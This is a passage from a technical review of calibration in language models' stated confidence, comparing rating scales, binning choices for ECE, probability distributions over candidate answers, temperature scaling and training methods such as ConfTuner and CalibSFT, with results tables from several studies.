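| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
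| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

GPT-5.2's ECE on the scale from 0 to 100 could be 0.051 or 0.102, depending only on the bins. As Dai and Wang point out, the ranking of the scales was the same with 10, 15 and 20 bins, but the size of the shorter scale's advantage depends on the type of bin. With ten bins of equal width, the shorter scale lowered ECE by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and 0.033 for Maverick. With bins that held equal numbers of replies, it lowered ECE by only 0.003 for each.

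Equal-mass bins aren't clearly better here. If 40% of the replies are 95, identical replies have to be split arbitrarily among several bins. A simpler solution is to give each value its own bin. This is easy with only 15 to 28 distinct values and leaves no bin edges to choose, although the rarest values will have very few replies.

The choice of bins makes no difference for a model that is overconfident at every value, since its ECE is then average confidence minus accuracy. This may be why Kim and Kang got similar results when they calculated ECE in four ways. The ECE gap between stated confidence and token probabilities changed by only 0.005 to 0.027. Their models' stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433.

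Differences between prompts are often small. In the test by Zong and colleagues, for example, the ECE of the decimal and percent formats differed by only 0.03. For a fairly well-calibrated model, the choice of bins alone can change ECE by that much.

### Too few values to choose a cutoff

Clustering is also a practical problem for anyone who wants to accept confident answers and send the rest to a person. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label 872 sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative and give its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight different values, and more than half its replies were 95.

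With so few confidence values, a user has few cutoffs to choose from. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to move to the next cutoff and set aside 39.7%.

Changing the range didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 9, the model used seven values, and most replies were 8 or 9. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the two ranges by the accuracy of the labels left after a user sets some share aside, averaged over all possible shares. Across four classification tasks, this was 0.713 for 0 to 100 and 0.716 for 0 to 9. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 0.771 and 0.773. Changing the range also made little difference to how useful the confidences were for GPT-4o mini and the large judges.

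Many researchers calculate this measure by drawing straight lines between the available cutoffs, as though a user could choose any point between them. This inflates the scores of methods that produce few distinct values. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the lines with steps, the score for agreement among four sampled answers fell from 0.808 to 0.683, and the method dropped from first to last among the five they compared.

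Their remedy is to use the probabilities of the digits as well as the digits themselves. When a model writes 95, it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. The new confidence is the average over these possibilities:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{first digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{second digit}=d).$$

If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the probability-weighted confidence is 87 + 4 = 91 instead of 95. On the movie reviews, this weighting increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the labels.

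Over the four tasks, the average accuracy of the retained labels rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but ECE barely changed (0.235 and 0.234). The method ranks the answers more finely without correcting the overconfidence. It needs access to token probabilities and a model that writes each digit as a separate token.

### How far to trust the advantage of 0 to 20

Some of Dai and Wang's figures look wrong. They report that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the GSM8K math problems, although their prompt told it to work step by step. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, a much older model, solved 93.6% of these problems when it reasoned first. GPT-5.2 should do at least as well, so the grading may have counted many correct answers as wrong.

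Such errors would make a model look overconfident. If GPT-5.2 actually solved about 95% of the problems, its most common reply, 95, would be close to correct. The errors affect the comparison between scales less, because the same grading presumably applied to all of them, but they also make it harder to see whether a scale helps a model give its wrong answers lower confidence.

The tables are also partly inconsistent. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU with the standard scale is 0.07 in one table and 0.082 in two others. Its ECE on the scale from 0 to 20 is 0.054 in one table and 0.051 in another, with the same number of bins. According to the text, ECE changes by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but the figures in the table give 24%. These discrepancies are smaller than the reported advantage of 0.03, but still large enough to matter.

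The claim that models cluster on a few round numbers is much better supported than the claim that 0 to 20 is the best scale. Clustering can be measured without grading answers or binning confidence scores, and Merdjanovska and colleagues also found it with other models and tasks. The claim about the 0 to 20 scale rests mainly on one study, and the only other test of it in this report found no improvement in ECE.

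### What this means for decimals

Dai and Wang didn't test a decimal scale, but a probability with two decimal places has 101 possible values, the same number as a whole-number scale from 0 to 100. If only the number of steps matters, switching from 95 to 0.95 should not affect calibration. A probability with one decimal place has 11 possible values, like the scale from 0 to 10. That scale had an average ECE of 0.123 across the six models, compared with 0.128 for 0 to 100, a difference too small to justify choosing one format over the other.

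Most prompts that ask for a decimal don't specify the number of decimal places. Even when the prompt says "between 0.0 and 1.0", a model may answer 0.9 to one question and 0.95 to the next. Two studies that both use "a scale from 0 to 1" may therefore get answers with different precision, and the studies would be easier to compare if their prompts specified the number of places.

If the scale matters because of the numbers a model habitually writes, decimals could have their own effect, since a model may have different habits for 0.95 and 95. The results with odd ranges show that such habits can be strong, but not whether decimals would make them better or worse. The direct swaps are also inconclusive, since 0 to 100 did better for small judges and 0 to 1 did better for GPT-4o mini. In the tests of reasoning models, bare decimals did worse than a list of ten labeled ranges, but that doesn't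 show how decimals compare with percentages.

Asking for a probability in steps of 0.05 also may not give the same benefit as the 0 to 20 scale, even though both allow 21 values. Models already tend to choose multiples of five on the scale from 0 to 100. If the 0 to 20 scale helps because 18 and 19 are unfamiliar ways to express high confidence, a prompt that allows 0.90 and 0.95 would bring back the familiar numbers.

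## Asking for a probability for every candidate answer

If a question has exactly one right answer, the probabilities of all the possible answers must add up to 1. A prompt can therefore ask a model to divide a total of 1 among competing answers, which a general confidence score doesn't allow. Percentages that add up to 100 would work just as well, so any benefit comes from the fixed total rather than the decimals.

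Suppose a model names Rubens as the painter of a portrait and gives that answer a probability of 0.95. When it has to list other candidates too, it might give Rubens 0.6, van Dyck 0.3 and Jordaens 0.1. The two replies contradict each other, because the first left only 0.05 for all other painters combined and the second gives them 0.4. A prompt that asks for a single number doesn't require the model to make that number consistent with the probabilities of other answers.

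The lower probability is better only if the model is often wrong on such questions. If it is right 60% of the time, always stating 0.95 gives a Brier score of 0.36, and always stating 0.6 gives 0.24 (lower is better). If it is right 95% of the time, the scores are 0.05 and 0.17, and listing other candidate answers has made the model underconfident.

### Several guesses with no fixed total

Psychology research has found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives to their own answer. Tian and colleagues applied this idea by extending their single-guess prompt to ask for two or four guesses, each with its own probability. They counted the guess with the highest probability as the answer. The prompt didn't require the probabilities to add up to 1, so a model could give 0.9 to one guess and 0.4 to another.

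The table gives the average ECE of their five models.

| Question set | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| SciQ | 0.220 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.382 | 0.365 | 0.256 |

Asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE for every model on SciQ and TruthfulQA. It made little difference on TriviaQA, where calibration was already good. But the lower ECE often didn't help a user choose which answers to trust. In nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, including all five on TruthfulQA, the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff, was worse with four guesses than with a single guess.

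### Dividing a total of 1

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares three prompts. All three tell the model to reason first and to write numbers from 0 to 1, so the scale can't explain differences in their results. The first asks for a single answer and its confidence, and the second asks for two guesses with a probability each. The third asks for a full distribution and adds the missing constraint that the numbers "must sum to 1.0". The answer with the highest number then counts as the model's answer.

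On multiple-choice questions, the model divides the total probability among the options. An open question has too many possible answers to list, so the prompt asks for fewer than five and requires "None of the above" as one of them. In the portrait example, the model could give Rubens 0.5, van Dyck 0.25, Jordaens 0.1 and "None of the above" 0.15. Without that last entry, the probabilities for the three painters would have to add up to 1, even if the right answer was probably someone else. Removing the entry raised ECE on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501 for the small model Qwen3-4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1.

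The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and from two medical sets, MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA. The open questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, where the answer is a diagnosis. The next table shows the average ECE of the four main models.

| Model | Multiple choice: one answer | Two guesses | Distribution | Open: one answer | Two guesses | Distribution |
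|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

The distribution had the lowest ECE and a better Brier score than the single number in all eight comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, the Brier score fell from 0.426 to 0.247 on multiple choice and from 0.609 to 0.333 on open questions. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 0.263 to 0.163 on multiple choice and from 0.288 to 0.210 on open questions.

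Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, so better answers can't explain these gains. AUROC rose in all eight comparisons, by between 0.012 and 0.112, which wouldn't have happened if the models had only lowered every number by the same amount. The largest rise was GPT-4.1's on multiple choice, from 0.648 to 0.760.

MedXpertQA, where Qwen3-4B got only about one question in six right, has a large effect on the averages. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on that benchmark fell from about 97% to 64%, a big improvement but still far too high.

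The smallest model gained the most, whereas in Yang and colleagues' study, asking for four ranked guesses helped large models and hurt small ones. The newer prompt requires the probabilities to add up to a fixed total and lets the model reason before it writes any numbers. The models are also newer. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

The method also worked for models trained to reason at length. GPT-5 mini's average ECE over the five sets fell from 0.154 to 0.104, and its AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.778.

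### Is the gain just arithmetic?

Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 could lower confidence without improving the model's judgment. If a model gives two answers 0.95 and 0.35, dividing both by their sum, 1.30, lowers them to 0.73 and 0.27. Wang, Ma and Liu tested this by removing the instruction about the total and rescaling the numbers themselves.

| Model and questions | ECE: model makes the total 1 | No fixed total | Rescaled afterward | AUROC: model makes the total 1 | Rescaled afterward |
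|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.202 | 0.391 | 0.145 | 0.670 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.331 | 0.435 | 0.302 | 0.681 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.136 | 0.223 | 0.109 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.718 | 0.674 |

Simple division gave a lower average ECE in three of the four rows, so arithmetic accounts for much of the improvement in calibration. But AUROC was higher in every row when the model balanced the numbers itself. The average ECE also overstates the benefit of division, which did best on the hardest questions, where almost any cut in confidence helps. On MedQA and MMLU-Pro, both models had a lower ECE when they balanced the numbers themselves.

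One reply in the paper suggests how giving a probability for every option can lower the top one. The question asks which practices advertising regulators forbid and has nine options. The model chose the same option with all three prompts, giving it 0.98 as a single answer, 0.95 as one of two guesses and 0.60 in the full distribution. The distribution first added up to 1.15, so the model cut the five least likely options from 0.05 each to 0.02 and left the top one at 0.60. In this case, the model had already set the top number lower when it compared the options, before it corrected the total.

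Longer instructions don't have the same effect. A detailed prompt told the model to consider alternative approaches and list its uncertainties, but still asked for one number. With it, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.301 on HotpotQA and 0.349 on MedCaseReasoning, compared with 0.170 and 0.030 when asked for a distribution.

### After reinforcement learning

The team also trained three small models with each prompt. The reward was higher for correct answers and lower for larger squared errors in the stated confidence. A model using the distribution prompt got a reward of −1 whenever its probabilities did not add up to 1.

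Training narrowed the gap between the prompts but didn't close it. On multiple choice, Qwen3-4B had an ECE after training of 0.318 when asked for a single number, 0.261 when asked for two guesses and 0.180 when asked for the distribution. On open questions, the figures were 0.254, 0.153 and 0.093. The distribution also had the lowest average ECE for the other two models, Llama 3.2 3B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

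On multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE more than training did. The untrained model with the distribution prompt had an ECE of 0.202, lower than that of the trained model when asked for a single number.

### Where listing rivals does harm

On MedQA, the easiest set, several of the stronger models had a higher ECE with the distribution than with a single number. DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.029 to 0.096, GPT-4.1's from 0.053 to 0.073 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.042 to 0.081. These models got 88% to 95% of the questions right, so they had little overconfidence to remove. Most likely, they became underconfident by leaving some probability for options they could have ruled out.

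Math caused a different problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B did worse with the distribution on every measure.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.734 | 0.239 | 0.240 | 0.741 |
| Two guesses | 0.684 | 0.281 | 0.271 | 0.774 |
| Distribution | 0.670 | 0.305 | 0.298 | 0.653 |

Wang, Ma and Liu point out that a calculation normally leads to one result, so the model has no natural alternatives to list. The figures fit this explanation. Assuming the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97% both with a single answer and with the distribution, so listing alternatives did not change its confidence, and ECE rose only because the model solved fewer problems. Reinforcement learning on math problems reversed most of the damage, bringing accuracy with the distribution to 0.740 and ECE to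 0.205.

The results were different for a larger model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 problems from four recent math contests, using close adaptations of the same three prompts. The average ECE was 0.40 with the single-number prompt and 0.32 with both the two-guess and distribution prompts. They calculated ECE on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a change in accuracy can't have caused the difference. With accuracy fixed at 50%, average confidence probably fell from about 90% to 82%.

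Asking for the distribution still lowered the model's accuracy. It solved 57.5% of the problems when it only had to reason and answer, 51.5% when it also had to state a confidence, 49.1% with the distribution and 44.9% with two guesses. Li and colleagues' results suggest that, for problems like these, it is better to solve the problem first and estimate confidence separately.

Listing other candidate answers also makes each reply longer. But when Wang, Ma and Liu combined several sampled replies per question on MMLU-Pro, asking for a probability distribution matched the best Brier score of the strongest alternative method with about a sixth of the computation.

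### Correcting a whole distribution

Temperature scaling, the correction fitted on graded questions, also works for a whole stated distribution, but it needs an extra step. It normally starts from logits, the raw scores that a model computes for the possible answers. The softmax function turns these scores *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature *τ* above 1 makes the distribution flatter, and one below 1 makes it sharper. A model that states probabilities in text gives no logits to put into the formula. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that using the stated probabilities in their place distorts them badly. With *K* possible answers and a temperature of 1, the result for any answer can't exceed *e*/(*K* − 1 + *e*), which is 0.73 for two answers and 0.04 for 60.

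They solve the problem by first inverting the softmax, which gives stand-ins for the logits:

$$z_i = \ln p_i + c$$

The constant *c* cancels out when the softmax is applied again, so the corrected probability is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

With two answers, this is the same correction Tian and colleagues used, with *β* = 1/*τ*. The table applies both methods to stated probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

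| Method | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Softmax of the probabilities, *τ* = 1 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Inverted first, *τ* = 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Inverted first, *τ* = 2 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

A temperature of 1 should leave the probabilities unchanged, but the direct method cuts 0.90 to 0.54 and gives the last two answers almost equal probabilities. With inversion, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability (0.949, 0.3 and 0.1) and divides by the total. Dividing by the total also corrects distributions that don't quite add up to 1, but a stated probability of 0 stays at 0.

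The team tested the method on Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral. The models sorted movie reviews into two classes, short texts into six emotions and spoken commands into 60 intents. At a sampling temperature of 0, average ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.048, and it fell in all nine combinations of model and task. The models' choices stayed the same, because the correction never changes the order of the answers to a question.

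The best temperature differed between models and tasks. On the movie reviews, it was 1.39 for Mixtral, which was overconfident, and 0.64 for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was underconfident. A temperature fitted to one model could therefore make another model's calibration worse.

### Do the numbers hold together?

A model's numbers can add up to 1 without reflecting a consistent judgment. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, offers some evidence from a related format, in which a model gives five estimates of the probability of a single statement and divides a total weight of 1 among them. The estimates aren't rival answers, but their weights must add up to 1, as the probabilities of candidate answers must.

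In each test, the model reads a description of an everyday scene and estimates how likely a statement about it is to be true. A separate request includes an extra sentence that should make the statement more or less likely. The table shows how many percentage points the stated probability moved in the expected direction, both when the model gave one number and when Jhang took the weighted average of the five numbers it gave.

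| Model | Replies with weights adding up to about 1 | Shift with one number | Shift with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 22–29% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93–94% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 100% | 25.3 | 22.8 |

Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme replies (at or below 5% or at or above 95%) from 30% to 4% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 14% for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. But Qwen3-8B's response to new information fell by over 40%, even though it got its weights right in more than nine out of ten replies. Its estimates also moved in the wrong direction more often. Less extreme numbers can therefore come from a model that responds less to the evidence. The scenes have no known true probabilities, so the study can't show which format was better calibrated.

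The study also varied how the new sentence was introduced. When the models gave one number, replacing "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that" reduced the shift in 13 of 15 model setups, as expected for hearsay. When asked for five estimates, gpt-6.1-sol gave estimates that were closer together after a stated fact than before it, and about 9% more spread out when the same fact was hearsay. A real measure of uncertainty should behave this way, but Qwen3-8B's estimates were less spread out after hearsay than after a stated fact.

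In a smaller test on GPT-4o mini, the average shift was 21.6 points when the model gave one number and 13.2 when it gave five weighted estimates. When it had to return the five estimates as bare data, without writing anything first, the weights still added up to about 1 in 99% of replies, but the shift fell to 6.7 points.

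## Training models to state probabilities, and how 2026 models score

The methods so far change only the request, not the model. Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities, because they can score a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, against the outcome. A phrase such as "fairly confident" can't be scored until someone decides what number it stands for.

In one comparison, prompting a model to check its own answers lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.357 to 0.340, while training lowered it to 0.036.

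### Why an honest probability earns the most

Suppose an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*. A common training reward is the outcome *z* minus the squared error, *z* − (*q* − *z*)², so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². The expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

As with the Brier score, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, it gets an average of 0.36 by stating 0.6 and about 0.24 by stating 0.95.

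The squaring is essential. If the reward were *q* for a right answer and −*q* for a wrong one, the expected reward would be (2*p* − 1)*q*, and the model would do best by stating 1 whenever its chance *p* of being right was above one half.

Training also needs to reward correct answers. If it used only the squared error, which the Brier score averages, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0. Under the combined reward, this strategy earns 0, while a model that tries to answer correctly and states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*² on average.

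### ConfTuner

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the squared error to the probabilities a model assigns to the confidence numbers it could write. Miao Xiong and Bryan Hooi worked on both this paper and the 2023 study that found severe overconfidence with a percent prompt.

The model first answers a question. At the point where it would write its confidence, the method reads the probability *π*ᵢ that the model gives to each whole number *i* from 0 to *N*. The loss is the average squared error over all these numbers:

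$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \pi_i \left(\frac{i}{N} - z\right)^2$$

If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90 or 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. Training moves probability toward lower numbers after a wrong answer and toward higher numbers after a right one. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

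The method needs only one answer per question and no target confidence. Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. An earlier method, SaySelf, used 100 answers to each of 90,000 questions.

The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets, before and after training.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
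| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

AUROC rose for all three models, so they had not just lowered every stated probability by the same amount. Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA but only from 0.190 to 0.128 on math word problems. When the team trained Llama on math problems instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231, so part of what it had learned was how often it is right on a particular kind of question.

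Training also cost some accuracy. Llama's fell from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA and from 71% to 67% on StrategyQA.

The trained Llama's average ECE was 0.108 when it stated its confidence after its answer and 0.177 when it stated it before, which suggests that having the written answer improves its confidence estimates. The method can also help with models that outsiders can't train. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own.

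### How far prompting falls short

The comparison at the start of this section comes from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning with the reward derived above. They compared the result with several alternatives on 500 factual questions:

| Method | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 | Exactly right answers |
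|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a decimal | 0.357 | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| Self-evaluation prompt | 0.340 | 39.7% | 24.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 69.4% | 24.5% |
| Supervised training on target confidences | 0.226 | 7.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.036 | 3.2% | 27.4% |

The self-evaluation prompt is a version of P(True), so its confidence comes from token probabilities, not from a second number the model states. The 0.340 is therefore weak evidence about other prompts. For example, asking GPT-4.1 to divide a total of 1 among candidate answers cut its ECE on open questions by more than half.

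The exact figures may also be unreliable, because Guo and colleagues report different ones elsewhere in the paper. Training lowered ECE from 0.647 to 0.133 in one table, from 0.408 to 0.119 in another and from 0.383 to 0.049 in a third. The third table gives an average confidence of 0.869 and an accuracy of 0.345 before training. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between them, 0.52, so the starting value of 0.383 must be wrong or follow another definition. Still, the reported reductions range from 71% to 90%, far more than the self-evaluation prompt achieved.

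The trained model also became better at recognizing hard questions. The correlation between its confidence on a question and the share of repeated attempts it got right rose from 0.18 to 0.52. On TriviaQA, however, it became too cautious. It got 68% of the answers right, but its average confidence was about 48%, and ECE barely improved, from 0.242 to 0.211.

### When ECE improves and ranking gets worse

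Even after training, Guo and colleagues' model used only seven different confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that habits like this can keep reinforcement learning from teaching a model which answers to doubt. They call the distribution of confidence values a model gives before this training its confidence prior. In the three open models they examined, fewer than 5% of replies gave a confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answer was wrong.

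The team trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with three different calibration rewards. During training, ECE fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, which means the models' average confidence moved closer to their accuracy. But their confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as AUROC fell from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680.

The cause is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model actually writes. Let *π*ᵢ be the probability of writing the *i*th confidence value, *u*ᵢ its expected reward and *J* the average reward over all the values. The training signal for that value is

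$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.3, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the other 1%. The training signal in favor of 0.3 is then about 0.004. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the signal would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. These experiments used eight attempts per question, and in eight attempts a value with a probability of 1% appears at least once only about 8% of the time.

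Moving from 0.95 to 0.85 is much easier for a model that already writes both. This reduces overconfidence on average, but it can happen for right and wrong answers alike. (ConfTuner's loss produces a signal of the same form, but it includes every possible number each time, so a low value doesn't have to turn up by chance.)

Although AUROC fell during training, the three finished models averaged 0.782 to 0.824 on eight sets of math problems, compared with 0.719 for the original model. One possible reason for the fall is that these methods skip training questions on which all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, which removes many of the questions that are easiest to rank.

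After training, the models' confidence still varied too little with difficulty. A model trained with RLCR, which uses the reward derived above, was 39 percentage points less accurate on a hard set, MinervaMath, than on an easier one, MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. The figures imply that the model was underconfident on the easier set and overconfident on the harder one.

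### Teaching the low numbers first

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave every answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate *s* and the answer's own outcome *z*:

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

If the model solves a question in 40% of its attempts, the right answers get a target confidence of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the success rate, but the model also learns to state lower confidence in its wrong answers.

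The model answered many questions either always correctly or always incorrectly, so 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1. The team therefore drew the same number of examples for each of 100 target values. When an answer was wrong, the team trained the model only on the confidence, not on the faulty reasoning.

The next table shows averages over eight sets of math problems and eight sets of general questions. The reinforcement learning method is RLCR, and all the training used math problems.

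| Training | Math: ECE | AUROC | General: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Adding CalibSFT lowered average ECE and raised average AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study, on both groups of questions. CalibSFT worked less well alone. It lowered AUROC on the general questions, and training on an equal number of examples for every target made the model far too underconfident on easy questions. On GSM8K, where the model solved about 95% of the problems, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. RLCR training then lowered it to 0.028.

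The expected calibration error (ECE) on general questions was still 0.182 after both kinds of training, so a model trained on one subject can remain badly calibrated on others.

Good calibration also doesn't make a model's probabilities consistent with each other. If a model gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.6 to its denial, someone betting at those probabilities would pay $1.20 for two bets that together return $1 whatever happens. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* found that models gave logically easier questions lower confidence than harder ones 31% of the time, and that common ways of reducing calibration error left such contradictions unchanged. Training that directly penalizes guaranteed betting losses made models more consistent than training on the Brier score did.

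### Probabilities, digits and labels

Wang and colleagues also repeated RLCR with different formats for the confidence. Each cell gives the result without CalibSFT, then with it.

| Format | Math: ECE | AUROC | General: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.177 → 0.159 | 0.736 → 0.796 | 0.241 → 0.203 | 0.642 → 0.677 |
| Whole number, 0 to 9 | 0.147 → 0.141 | 0.790 → 0.841 | 0.263 → 0.167 | 0.670 → 0.694 |
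| Decimal, targets in steps of 0.05 | 0.141 → 0.121 | 0.818 → 0.861 | 0.328 → 0.193 | 0.687 → 0.712 |
| Decimal, targets in steps of 0.01 | 0.141 → 0.086 | 0.818 → 0.863 | 0.328 → 0.182 | 0.687 → 0.713 |

The two decimal rows have the same figures without CalibSFT because the step size applies only to CalibSFT's targets. Decimals had the highest AUROC throughout, partly because a scale with only three labels produces many ties. Their advantage in ECE was less consistent, since without CalibSFT they had the highest ECE on the general questions and the labels had the lowest.

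The scoring explains some of this. The three labels count as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a model that says "high" every time is scored as if it had stated 0.75. That limits its overconfidence on hard questions, but gives it an ECE of 0.20 on a set where it gets 95% right.

The decimal prompt asks the model how certain it is of its answer, so this tests a probability scale with confidence wording. The test did not include a percent format for comparison.

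Two other tests in training also favored finer scales. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.133 with decimals and 0.234 with an integer format under the same reward. In ConfTuner, a scale from 0% to 100% did slightly better on HotpotQA than one from 0 to 9 (0.041 against 0.061). None of these tests compares decimals with percentages of the same precision, such as 0.95 with 95%. The finer scales may have done better only because they give a trained model more values with which to express what it has learned.

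### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

Most people use models as their developers release them. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 such models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google state probabilities. Its co-authors include Daniel Yang, who led the study of seventeen prompts.

The prompt asked for the "probability" that the model had answered correctly, written as a whole number between 0 and 100. Yang's earlier study did not include probability wording without decimals, and this prompt is close to that combination. In the prompt, 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among the four options. All the models got the same prompt, so we can't tell from the results whether its wording or scale helped.

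The 200 private questions cover four areas: moving objects, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. A person answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows some of the results. The last column is *a*(1 − *a*), the score each model would get by always stating its average accuracy *a* as its confidence.

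| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
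| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower ECE and, before rounding, a very slightly lower Brier score. Gemini's higher accuracy helped its Brier score, since it could have scored 0.143 by giving the same confidence for every answer. Its actual confidences improved on that score by 28%. Opus improved on its own constant-confidence score by 44%, and the human tester by 50%. Opus made more mistakes than Gemini but offset them with more informative confidences, which ranged over the whole scale and were clearly higher for right answers.

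Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than if it had given the same confidence for every answer. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and they had little relation to its accuracy. It was one of the newest models in the test, so newer models aren't always better calibrated.

On the questions about unknowable facts, the better models tended to state 25% but guessed right more often than that. They may have stated 25% partly because the prompt gave 25 as the number for a random guess.

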